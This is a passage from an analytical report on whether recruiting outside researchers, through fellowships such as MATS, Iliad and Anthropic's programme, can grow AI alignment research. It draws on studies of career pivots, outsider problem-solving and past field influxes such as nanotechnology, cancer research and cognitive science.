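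The most encouraging finding for alignment recruiters is that reluctant applicants became committed scientists, though this took two or three years. Doctors who stayed for two years published 48% more papers over their careers than those who never went, and those who stayed for at least three published about twice as many, though the most promising doctors were probably also more likely to stay on. The doctors were young, and most were moving from treating patients into research. A software engineer who joins an alignment group is making a similar move, unlike a number theorist who already has a research career. Azoulay and colleagues add that later attempts to copy the programme elsewhere had little success. The draft had concentrated an extraordinary number of able young doctors in one place, and a fellowship cannot do that.

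### Who gets a place

MATS is much shorter. It pairs each fellow with a mentor for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and many mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. For summer 2026 it offered places to about 120 of about 2,200 applicants, or about one in 18, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the unsigned analysis.

MATS says it welcomes technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning. But in the summer 2026 round, applicants to its largely experimental "empirical" track lost marks if their background was far from the mentors' subjects. Research skills made up half of an applicant's score, and MATS multiplied that half by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. A logician's 9 out of 10 for research skills would fall to 5.4, below an interpretability student's 6. Mathematical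 ability made up only 7% of the total. These rules are sensible for finding people who can finish a project in 12 weeks, but they put the outsiders the Alignment Project hopes to attract at a disadvantage. MATS has a separate theory track, which may suit them better.

Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, does nearly the opposite. It selects people by their estimated mathematical strength, according to the *Announcing* page for its autumn 2026 programmes. Its Intensive is a taught course of three or four weeks, with more mathematics and less coding than a typical course for alignment engineers, and is aimed mainly at people with degrees in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The April 2026 course took 16 of 40 applicants, and Iliad scheduled four more courses between August and November. It also runs a three-month mentored fellowship for people who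 are ready to start research.

Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship, which began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has taken more than 200 since early 2025. Successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, though Anthropic does not say how many came from each. The fellowship is probably harder to get into than MATS. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) repeats an estimate that it accepts about 1.6% of applicants, compared with 3–10% at other selective full-time programmes.

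None of these figures shows how many places went to people who had already published in another field. In MATS's ninth cohort, 28% of applicants had a doctorate, up from 20% in the sixth, but many of those doctorates could be in machine learning.

### What alumni figures leave out

In August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni, and it says 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Earlier that year it reported 80% for those who had finished before 2025. The share may have fallen because some alumni left the field or because the 2025 graduates had not yet found jobs. The 75% includes more than alignment work, since MATS also trains people for policy and security.

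An outside count gives a similar result. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% were still in AI safety. He had no formal definition of AI safety work, used AI tools for some of the data, and could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who had left the field might well not do. He also estimated that about 30 of the 647 worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. About a fifth had done more than one fellowship, so adding up the alumni totals of different programmes would count some people twice.

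Surveys of alumni are more selective still. In 2024, MATS surveyed the graduates of its first four programmes. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, by the pseudonymous utilistrutil (2024), reports that 78% of those who replied were working on alignment or control. But only 72 people, or 46%, replied. If none of the others were doing such work, the true share would be 36%. The unsigned analysis of MATS's records treats a later survey, with 123 replies, as an upper bound on the programme's effect, because successful alumni were more likely to answer.

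Even perfect records of what fellows do afterward would overstate a fellowship's effect, because some fellows would have gone into research anyway. At the NIH, 69% of trainees went into research, but so did 46% of the applicants who never joined. When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done otherwise, 50% said independent research, 46% said studying on their own, and 41% said a job at a technology company. They could choose more than one answer, and the research need not have been on alignment, but many of them were clearly heading toward research already.

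A fellowship can also help its alumni without adding anyone to the field. In the later survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills make the field more capable, but if a safety team has one vacancy, a good reference only affects who fills it.

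MATS could produce a much better estimate from records it already has. Its applications predict fellows' performance poorly, explaining 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test that helped determine who got in did not predict the ratings at all. Predictions always look weaker among people who have already been selected, but the results suggest that luck had a lot to do with who got a place. If so, the roughly 63 people on the waiting list in summer 2026 would make a good comparison group for the 120 who received offers, much like the NIH's unsuccessful applicants. Combining several cohorts would give a firmer answer.

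### How many people mentors can train

In summer 2023, 61% of MATS fellows said that at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor. If experienced researchers are scarce, their time limits how many newcomers the field can train.

There was no general shortage of willing mentors in the winter of 2024–25. According to *MATS mentor selection*, 87 researchers offered to take a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have places for about 80. MATS chose mentors based on which research directions experts considered most promising. The limit on places may have been money, office space, or the number of mentors whose work the experts rated highly.

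How far their time goes depends mostly on how long each newcomer needs. Suppose that 100 mentors each supervise 2.5 people at a time throughout the year:

| Supervision for each newcomer | People trained per year |
|---|---|
| 12 weeks, with three cohorts a year | 750 |
| One year | 250 |
| Two years, the shortest full term at the NIH | 125 |

Few mentors would take part in every cohort, so the first figure is a ceiling. MATS has been more cautious, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort. It now runs three fellowships a year, so a similar ratio would produce 360 graduates a year. If 75% stayed in the field, that would be 270 people. If half of those would have joined anyway, MATS would have added 135, which is a lot for a field that had roughly 600 technical staff in September 2025.

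On these numbers, mentors could support rapid growth if 12 weeks of mentoring were enough. But the NIH evidence is about programmes at least eight times as long, and MATS evidently thinks many fellows need more time too. It offers extensions of 6 to 12 months with continued mentoring, and accepts more than 80% of the fellows who apply. If most fellows stay for a year, the limit on growth is closer to the table's middle row.

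Companies have a good reason to lend their researchers as mentors, because they can hire the fellows afterwards. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there on AI safety. This makes supervision more plentiful for people who want a job at an AI company, but a mentor who helps a professor who plans to return to a university doesn't gain a future colleague.

### A doctoral student and a tenured professor

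MATS is attractive to doctoral students. It pays $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and provides up to $16,000 a month for computing in the technical tracks. The summer cohort fits between academic years. The student gets a project, a mentor who can recommend them to employers, and a chance to change fields before becoming known in the old one. The main drawback is a delay to the thesis.

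A tenured professor would find much of this useless or inconvenient. A professor doesn't need a stronger CV or a reference, and the next cohort runs from January to April, when most professors are teaching. At Anthropic, mentors propose the projects and fellows choose among them, which suits a beginner better than someone who has run a research group for fifteen years. The professor does lack familiarity with the new field, and perhaps a colleague to discuss it with.

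A few programmes come closer to that. The *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* offered mathematicians and physicists six weeks with established mentors, in London or remotely, to develop a research proposal. It paid $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority. Visitors to the Sydney programme could ask a UK AISI researcher about the field and hear about interpretability from Chris Olah of Anthropic, without committing to a project. Tsimerman's institute will give professors more time, through semester-long visits.

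MATS also has a residency for people with their own research agenda. Larkin reports that it lasts 6 to 24 months, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people annually. Residents need to spend only a third of their time in a MATS office. A professor could do it on sabbatical, but would already need an alignment agenda worth pursuing, so it works better as a second step into the field than as a first.

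A professor may merit more mentoring than a student, because a professor can go on to supervise others. Someone who has four doctoral students at a time, each for five years, trains 16 over two decades. If half of them worked on alignment, the professor's single semester with a good mentor would eventually have produced eight new researchers. That depends on the professor staying in the field, and the NIH study doesn't show whether they would, since its doctors were at the start of their careers.

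Professors who can't get away for the 12 weeks could send a student. The student would come back with a project and a contact in the field, and the professor would learn the subject while supervising the rest of the thesis. This would take no extra mentors, and the professor could find out whether alignment was interesting before giving anything up.

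## Whether newcomers do good work

A professor who moves into alignment gives up years of experience in judging which results to trust and which ideas will fail, so the new work may be worse than the old. But someone without the habits of insiders may see things that insiders have missed. Good evidence supports both expectations.

### The pivot penalty

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to a paper's impact when its authors move away from their earlier work. It covers 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. For each paper, it compares the journals cited with those the same author cited over the previous three years. Pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 0 when the author cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 when the lists have no journal in common.

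Suppose 60% of a scientist's past citations went to journal A and 40% to journal B, while the new paper cites B and C equally:

| Journal | Past work | New paper | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.20. Dividing this by the lengths of both lists gives their similarity. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared shares, so the lengths are √(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.72 and √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71. The similarity is therefore 0.20 ÷ (0.72 × 0.71) = 0.39, and the pivot size is about 0.61.

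For example, a researcher who had studied crime statistics scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the COVID-19 epidemic. Another, who moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine, scored 0.51. A third, who had already worked on a related coronavirus in camels, scored 0.18 for a COVID-19 paper.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. A paper in a field new to its author typically has a pivot size of about 0.7, whereas other papers average about 0.5. That difference in pivot size is associated with a hit rate about two percentage points lower, a relative drop of around 40%. Papers with large pivots were also harder to publish. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots were later published, but only two-thirds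 of those with the largest pivots were published within five years.

Papers with large pivots were less likely to be breakthroughs, as well as less likely to be moderate successes. At every threshold Hill and colleagues tried, from the most-cited 10% to the most-cited 0.1%, papers in the lowest tenth for pivot size were three to seven times as likely to qualify as those in the highest tenth. The papers with large pivots were original in one sense, because they cited combinations of journals that rarely appear together. But successful papers usually add a few unusual combinations to a mostly conventional base, which these papers tended to lack. This difference doesn't explain their lower success rate, because the gap was just as clear among papers with almost equally conventional references.

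### Whether the move is to blame

Scientists who make big moves may be weaker than those who stay put, so Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person. Among papers from 2005 to 2010, going from a pivot size of 0 to 1, the largest possible move, lowered the chance of a hit by 7.5 percentage points when they compared papers across all authors, and by 4.1 points when they compared papers by the same author. Differences between people therefore accounted for almost half of the penalty in that sample. Entering a new field usually increases pivot size by 0.2, which would lower the chance of a hit by about 0.8 points for the same author.

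Some of the remaining loss could be due to reputation, since readers in the new field don't know the author. But when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author in the same journal, which presumably had much the same readers, the loss was still 3.1 points.

A scientist might also move because the old line of work has run out of ideas, and would have written weaker papers even without moving. Retractions help test this because they give scientists a reason to move that has little to do with their own ideas. Hill and colleagues followed scientists who had cited, but not written, one of 13,455 retracted papers, and compared them with scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, those who had cited the paper at least twice increased their pivot size by 0.037 more than the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 points more.

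If the move caused the whole fall, a pivot from 0 to 1 would lower the hit rate by about 19 points, more than four times the estimate from comparing an author's own papers. Forced moves may be much worse than chosen ones, but a retraction can also hurt a scientist in other ways, for instance by ruining a half-finished project that relied on the false result. A smaller test followed 843 psychologists who had repeatedly cited findings that later failed to replicate. Their pivot size rose by only 0.014, and their hit rate fell by 1.5 points. If the move caused that whole fall too, a full pivot would lower the hit rate by more than 100 points, which is impossible. These tests are therefore better evidence that moving hurts than of how much it hurts. They may also be a closer match for mathematicians whose projects an AI system has just finished than for people who apply to an alignment fund by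 choice.

COVID-19 drew researchers toward a subject instead of pushing them away from one. The pandemic papers were too new to have collected many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each by how often its journal's past papers had become hits. Larger pivots again went with lower impact, even among papers by the same person. But impact fell with pivot size in only 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% for other papers that year. Small samples may explain part of the difference, and so may the subject's newness, since even virologists had no earlier literature on this virus to master.

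The penalty for pivoting persisted regardless of grants, collaborators or career stage. Papers by larger teams and by teams with new co-authors had more impact on average, but within each group, larger pivots still did worse. The same was true of papers that acknowledged a grant. The grant result is weak evidence about the Alignment Project, because few papers with large pivots acknowledged any funding, and most grants are not meant to pay for a change of field. Among equally productive authors, the penalty for a full pivot was 5.0 points for those in the first three years of their careers and 3.1 points for those with at least ten years of experience. That gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that beginners avoid the penalty.

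Some of the disadvantage starts before a newcomer has written anything in the new field. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) estimates that an average change of discipline lowers an applicant's chance of getting into a doctoral programme by 0.8 percentage points, from 15%. The estimated penalty was 74% smaller for applicants with a recommender in the target field, though this reduction was statistically significant only on two other measures, not on the study's main one. If the reduction is real, mentors help newcomers partly by vouching for them, whether or not they also improve the newcomers' work.

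### What citations can miss

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had one reviewer assess a preprint of the pivot study. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the reviewer praised the preprint's data and breadth but thought it said too little about the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer was also concerned that the rewards of a move might come at a different time and that journals' preferences might have changed, and questioned the decision to measure distance by journals instead of fields.

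The published version has tests that bear on two of these. The penalty was similar whether Hill and colleagues counted citations over two, five or ten years, and it remained when they measured distance using 154 fields. The point about benefits is harder to answer with citations. A mediocre paper on an urgent problem may be worth more than an excellent paper on a minor one, and a paper that falls between two fields may get few citations because researchers in each see it as belonging to the other.

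How newcomers do if they stay also matters a great deal to a recruiter, because a decade of good work would outweigh two weak papers. The penalty is little guide to this. A logician's first alignment paper has a large pivot size, but after three years in the field, a new alignment paper by the same logician cites much the same literature as the last few and counts as a small pivot. The main measure therefore captures the penalty for arriving. Hill and colleagues also compared each paper with the author's whole career and still found a penalty, but that version does not separate a newcomer's first paper in a field from the fifth.

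The measure also works poorly in parts of computer science. Publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal, so a researcher who never changes topic can appear to pivot every year. Ten of 153 fields showed no penalty, and the largest three of those ten were small areas of computing, such as distributed computing and hardware. The larger computing fields had the usual penalty. Much alignment research appears at conferences, so comparing the text of papers would be a better way to measure its pivot penalty.

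### After a star dies

Outsiders do much better in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), which followed biomedical subfields after 452 eminent scientists died while still active. Their median age at death was 61, and about 41% died suddenly. The study used the same PubMed algorithm as Myers to find the subfields around each scientist's recent papers, and compared them with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

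After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. In the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that non-collaborators published 8.6% more on average. The extra papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Many were by people new to the subfield and drew on different literature from insiders' papers.

Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and most of the new entry was in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished one. Living stars did not appear to keep outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. After a star died, though, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. Entry also appeared weaker in tight-knit subfields and in those organised around a narrow set of techniques.

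These outsiders chose to enter a subfield when it had just become more open to new ideas, and presumably when they had one to offer. A funder that pays a hundred professors to change topic will get some like that, and others who switch because they need a grant. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other sciences, and mention pure mathematics, where teams are very small, as an example of a science that is organised differently.

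### Problems that had beaten the experts

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) found that the further a solver's expertise lay from the field of a scientific problem, the more likely their solution was to win. The study covered 166 problems that 26 companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories. The companies posted them through InnoCentive, which offered cash for solutions, to a network of up to 80,000 scientists, and more than 12,000 expressed interest. Reviewers judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. Solvers found answers to 29.5% of the problems.

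Women also did better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani treat being a woman as a sign of distance from the scientific establishment, and argue that people on the margins of a profession look at problems differently. For example, a physicist used principles of electromagnetism to solve a problem that a company had thought belonged to chemical engineering.

The companies' own chemists had usually tried the obvious chemistry before anyone posted the problem. What remained was a set of problems on which the usual expertise had failed, which gave other kinds of expertise a better chance than they would have had on a random problem. Solvers also chose what to attempt. A biologist with nothing to offer on a question about polymers could ignore it, so the biologists who entered were mostly those who thought they saw a way in. (The solvers rated their own distance from each problem, which makes the measure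 rougher than pivot size.)

Jeppesen and Lakhani argue that this method requires a clear statement of the problem and of what would count as a solution. Their historical example is the British prize of 1714 for finding longitude at sea, which specified how accurate a solution had to be. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, thought only astronomy could succeed. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock, and the judges could check the result without sharing his view of it.

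### The quality of COVID-19 research

Citations and contest wins are indirect signs of quality. Medical researchers can assess quality more directly with checklists of what a sound study should do. Several groups applied these checklists to COVID-19 research, which hundreds of thousands of scientists worked on.

Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, matched 539 of the pandemic's early clinical papers with papers of the same design that the same journals had published a year before. The COVID-19 papers scored lower on every design:

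| Type of study | COVID-19 papers | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Case series (average score out of 5) | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies (average score out of 8) | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control studies (average score out of 8) | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Diagnostic studies (share with a low risk of bias) | 23% | 45% |

Journals had accepted the typical COVID-19 paper in 13 days, compared with 110 for the earlier ones.

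Part of the gap was unavoidable, because in May 2020 nobody could have followed a COVID-19 patient for a year. The checklist for case series gives a point for following patients long enough, and 57% of the COVID-19 papers got that point, compared with 97% of the others. That item accounts for about 40% of the gap in case series, and a similar item accounts for more than a quarter of the gap in cohort studies. Other faults were less excusable. Excluding case series, only 4 of 262 COVID-19 papers had calculated in advance how many patients they needed, compared with 30 of 262 earlier papers.

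*Following the science?* found a larger gap in four leading medical journals, even though it compared papers from the same months. Reviewers rated 33% of the COVID-19 papers as having a low risk of bias, against 73% of the others. But Smith, DeVito and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics*, looked at registered plans for drug trials and found no general decline. COVID-19 trials were, if anything, more likely than earlier trials to have a control group and to assign patients at random. Smith and colleagues call their results inconclusive, and a registered plan doesn't show how well researchers carried it out. The findings may also differ because the studies looked at different kinds of research. A doctor can quickly write up existing patient records, and 85% of the matched COVID-19 papers in Jung's study were based on such records. A drug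 trial needs a team, a protocol and ethical approval, which gives people more time to object to a bad design.

None of the three studies separated newcomers from specialists. Emergency doctors who had treated lung infections throughout their careers were also in a hurry, so the evidence bears more on haste than on inexperience. Among the COVID-19 case series and cohort studies, the papers that journals accepted fastest tended to score lower, which also points to haste.

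Weak papers can lead other researchers to waste effort. Jung and colleagues describe how early enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment rested on limited data, including one poorly designed study that came out quickly. By the end of June 2020, researchers had registered 230 trials of the treatment, and later studies did not confirm the benefit. A flawed early claim that some training method makes AI systems honest could attract newcomers in the same way, because they would struggle to spot the flaws.

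### Which of these cases alignment resembles

Newcomers can do worse on average and still produce much of a field's best work because there are so many of them. Suppose 200 specialists and 1,000 newcomers each write one paper, with the specialists' hit rate matching that for the smallest pivots and the newcomers' matching that for the largest. The specialists produce about 15 hits and the newcomers 22. Adding the newcomers more than doubles the number of hits but lowers the share of papers that are hits from 7.4% to about 3%. Whether this helps the field depends on how easily it can find the newcomers' 22 hits and ignore their other 978 papers.

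InnoCentive's companies could sort entries easily because they could test a proposed solution and discard it if it failed. Answers to Levine's question about how long a proof two cooperating programs need are also easy to sort, since a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. Most alignment research is harder to sort. Somebody who proposes a way to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors has to convince readers that the method will work in situations nobody has tested, and finding a flaw takes a specialist's time. The ELK contest fell in between, since it had a stated problem but the judges still had to think of new counterexamples. Few of its good entries took an approach that was new to ARC, a weaker record for outsiders than InnoCentive's, although a large staff of experts had not already spent years failing to solve ARC's problem.

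The age of a field should also matter. A newcomer to cardiology competes with people who have absorbed decades of results, while much of what alignment researchers know about current AI systems is only a few years old. Machine learning offers some evidence that old expertise can become a burden when a field changes quickly. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, researchers who stuck closely to their earlier topics published more, but after deep learning took over in 2013 their work tended to have less impact, a disadvantage that grew gradually over the decade. Those who changed topics mostly stayed within machine learning, so the result applies better to a computer-vision researcher who takes up interpretability than to an economist who takes up alignment.

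Alignment also has something in common with the tight-knit subfields that outsiders avoided in Azoulay's study. It is small, a few well-known people shaped its central questions, and some of them advise the funders. Newcomers with unwelcome ideas may well stay away, so those who do arrive will tend to agree with the insiders already. Nobody has tested whether this happens. If it does, a funder could lose the main benefit of recruiting outsiders even if the number of applications doesn't fall.

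Nobody has measured the pivot penalty in alignment either, and citations would not satisfy sceptics such as Yudkowsky, who doubts that the field can recognise good work. For a more independent test, an analyst could take methods for monitoring or training AI systems that newcomers and specialists published in 2025, and try them on models that came out later. Suppose 50% of the specialists' methods still worked, but only 30% of those from newcomers' first papers. If 50% of the methods in the newcomers' third papers worked, the penalty would look temporary, lasting only while they learned the subject. But newcomers whose first attempts failed are more likely to have left, which would raise the average even if nobody had improved, so the analyst would have to compare the third papers with first papers by the same people.

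## How an influx changed other fields

Newcomers can change a field even when their work is good. Once they outnumber the original members, they help decide what the field's name covers and which questions researchers can get grants and jobs to study. This happened, or people feared it would, in nanotechnology, information theory, cancer research and cognitive science, and a critic or historian of each field has tried to explain why.

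### Money and the word "nano"

Nanotechnology began as a proposal to build tiny machines by placing individual atoms and molecules. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised the idea in the 1980s, and others speculated about robots that would swim through the blood and destroy cancer cells. By the time the US government launched a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, many scientists were using the word for other work. *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003) quotes Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to the subject, as saying that scientists were doing chemistry, biology and materials science at small sizes and "dressing" it up with the name.

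Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, followed five communities in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. She places futurists and government officials at the core of the field, and scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers at its edge. The core groups at first welcomed more people and a broader meaning of "nanotechnology", because a bigger field attracted more money and attention. The money then drew in the outer groups, some of whom broadened the meaning further to make the field grow. When the broad meaning later threatened the core groups' identity and access to money, they tried to narrow it again. If a funder broadens a definition to attract applicants, some of them will probably resist a later narrowing, because their grants would depend on the broad definition.

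A vague definition also affects why people join. Grodal and Granqvist (2014) found in *Great Expectations* that emotional responses to what others said about nanotechnology were important in decisions to get involved. Granqvist and Laurila found that popular stories made people receptive to the new science, but that scientists who drew on those stories left their work more open to outside interference.

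The nearest thing to a measure of relabelling is a count of words. *Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology* examined 21 years of papers that analysts class as nanotechnology. In the early 1990s, fewer than 10% of them used a term beginning with "nano". By 2010 nearly 80% did. Michael Grieneisen and Minghua Zhang found a similar rise in nanotechnology journals, from 21.5% to 80% in twenty years, according to Advanced Science News' *What’s in a Name?*

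If researchers in the early 1990s had already been studying everything they studied in 2010, about 70 of every 100 papers in 2010 would have the prefix "nano" only because the wording had changed. The true figure must be lower, because some topics, such as carbon nanotubes, were new and had the prefix in their names. Scientists may also adopt a word because their colleagues use it, rather than to attract funding. But a chemist who adds "nano" to an old line of work may be counted for the first time, and a study of nanotechnology papers alone would not show that the work was old. *Impact of Nanotechnology on Chemistry* reports that nanotechnology's share of papers in chemistry journals rose from 12% in 1996–97 to 26% in 2006–07, but that figure also mixes new work with new wording. To separate them, an analyst would have to compare each chemist's papers from before and after the funding arrived.

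### Shannon's complaint

Information theory was much more clearly defined, but its vocabulary still spread. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 to study how efficiently engineers can send messages. Its central quantity, entropy, measures how unpredictable a source is. A fair coin produces one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time produces about 0.47 bits, so an engineer can compress a long record of its tosses to less than half the length.

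Eight years later, Shannon complained in *The Bandwagon* (1956) that scientists in biology, psychology, linguistics, economics and other fields were taking up his ideas partly because they were fashionable. He feared that the subject's popularity would collapse when people realised that "a few exciting words like information, entropy, redundancy" did not solve all their problems. For example, a psychologist could calculate the entropy of a conversation to learn how few bits an engineer would need to transmit it, but not whether the listener understood it.

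Shannon expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields, but only after slow work with hypotheses and experiments. He wrote that if people sometimes behave like an ideal decoder, that is a fact about people, so researchers have to test it in many situations. He also criticized his own colleagues for overselling the subject and asked them to publish a few first-rate papers instead of many half-finished ones.

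His one-page editorial names no offenders and counts no papers, so it is weak evidence of how much bad work there was. The collapse he feared did not destroy the subject, because its core consists of theorems that stay true even when psychologists use the word "entropy" loosely. Some of the borrowing was also useful. Developers now train language models by minimising cross-entropy, a quantity from information theory.

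### How cancer became a problem about genes

Newcomers to cancer research changed the field's main question. Until the mid-1970s, immunologists, virologists, geneticists, hormone specialists and others each studied the disease in their own way. Molecular biologists had little part because they could not yet manipulate the DNA of complex cells. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, the sociologist Fujimura (1988) explains how molecular biologists and tumour virologists persuaded much of the field to treat cancer as a disease of DNA. She drew on interviews and laboratory observations up to 1986.

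The molecular biologists and virologists offered other scientists a theory and the methods for working on it. The theory was that cancer begins when something turns certain normal genes into cancer genes, or oncogenes. The methods let a laboratory copy genes, read them and move them between cells. This had once taken rare skill, but by the early 1980s a newcomer could follow recipes in a manual and order the materials by post. Walter Gilbert, who helped invent a way of reading DNA, gave a gene to a student who had never read DNA before. Seven months later the student had correctly worked out about 1,000 bases, the letters of the genetic code.

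In a 1987 article, Fujimura had already described how scientists construct "doable" problems. The oncogene researchers proposed questions that other scientists could investigate using the new techniques and equipment their laboratories already had or could easily get. The results would also satisfy funders and journals. One researcher told her that the routine was to identify a protein, clone its gene, then sequence the gene. The researcher said there was always money for sequencing, although it might not solve the cancer problem.

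One senior scientist who had spent years studying how radiation makes cells cancerous sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn the new methods, so that they could test whether radiation alters or moves the genes that can become oncogenes. They were still studying radiation and cancer, but had replaced a broad question with one that a student could answer. If enough laboratories do the same, the way the field frames its subject changes, even though no one decided to change it.

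Career pressure also led people to join. A graduate student in immunology changed his thesis topic after his professor pointed out where the funding was. Another senior researcher told Fujimura that new assistant professors need quick results to win their first grant, so they add a small piece to a popular subject and avoid the fundamental problems. She concludes that by 1984 people were joining mainly because so many others had. Her interviews make this believable but cannot show how many scientists joined for that reason.

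The NIH created a category for oncogene research in 1983, and it grew from 54 projects and $5.5 million that year to 648 projects and $103.2 million by 1987. Some of that growth may be relabelling, since applicants had more and more reason to mention oncogenes. Vincent DeVita, who directed the National Cancer Institute, told Fujimura that the institute's $198 million for molecular genetics in 1984 funded some people who came across oncogenes while looking for something else. He also said that nobody in Congress understood the term "molecular genetics", so he talked to them about oncogenes. But the scientists had to learn new techniques, which is hard to fake. NIH spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987, and that category predates the oncogene label.

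Research into other approaches declined. DeVita said the institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% in six years, for scientific reasons. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a leading cancer centre, shifted from immunology to molecular biology and replaced its leadership.

This is probably the most encouraging case in the history of science for recruiters such as Levine, who want to offer outsiders well-posed problems. Nobody had to require grant recipients to include molecular biologists, as the National Cancer Institute later did with physicists. But whoever writes the problems also strongly influences what the field studies.

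### Psychologists in cognitive science

Cognitive science began in the 1970s as an effort to study the mind by combining psychology, AI, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology. In *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, Gentner (2019) sampled authors in the field's main journal, *Cognitive Science*, and found that psychologists made up about a quarter of them in 1978 and over half in 2008.

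Núñez, Allen, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, concluded that the field never became coherent and that psychology had largely absorbed its research. They looked at where authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* worked, which journals were linked to it by citations, what subjects the field's teachers had doctorates in, and what its undergraduates studied. Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, quotes their finding that 3% of the journal's authors were in philosophy departments and 1% in anthropology departments. Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2014), in *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, found a similar pattern in the journal's references, which became more interdisciplinary in the 1980s and 1990s and then moved back toward cognitive psychology.

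Psychology could have come to dominate cognitive science without anyone planning it. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, estimates that psychology has ten to a hundred times as many potential contributors as anthropology, so a journal equally open to both would publish mostly psychology. Once psychologists are in the majority, they do most of the reviewing. Gentner complains that reviewers insisted on experiments with human subjects even when a paper presented a sound computer simulation. An AI researcher facing that demand has to become partly a psychologist to publish in the field. Gentner adds that people find it easier to recognise excellent work in their own area, which would make a majority grow even if every reviewer tried to be fair.

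Departures can also change a field's mix of disciplines. The share of submissions that listed AI or computer science as a subject fell from 25.3% in the early 2000s to 11.6% in the late 2010s. Gentner notes that many AI researchers had gone to work in industry on projects that did not require them to think about the mind.

Whether any of this counts as failure depends on what the founders wanted. Gentner asked two of them, Don Norman and Allan Collins, and neither said he had aimed for a single unified science. In a reply whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, Núñez and colleagues say that the field has always brought several disciplines together without merging them. Coltheart objects that an author's department is a poor guide to a paper's content, and psychologists can indeed write papers that draw on linguistics. In a doctoral thesis, *Bilişsel Bilimde Disiplinlerarasılık*, Alaşehir compared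 texts and found a fairly balanced engagement with psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science. So psychology's dominance is clearer in the author lists than in the ideas.

Psychologists' dominance may also have peaked. Authors listed psychology as a subject in 78% of submissions in 2002–06 and 71% in 2015–19. Coltheart's data for 2021 give a share of about 62%.

### What happens when a field gets very large

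Growth may slow a field down even if nobody relabels anything and the newcomers come from the right disciplines. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. As a subject published more papers each year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous. In electrical engineering the shares changed like this:

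| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The list of most-cited papers also changed more slowly in larger subjects. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation, where 1 means the order stayed the same, was about 0.25 in subjects with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000. New papers were less likely to displace old ones. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. By that measure, 49% of papers were disruptive when a subject published 1,000 a year, and 13% when it published 100,000.

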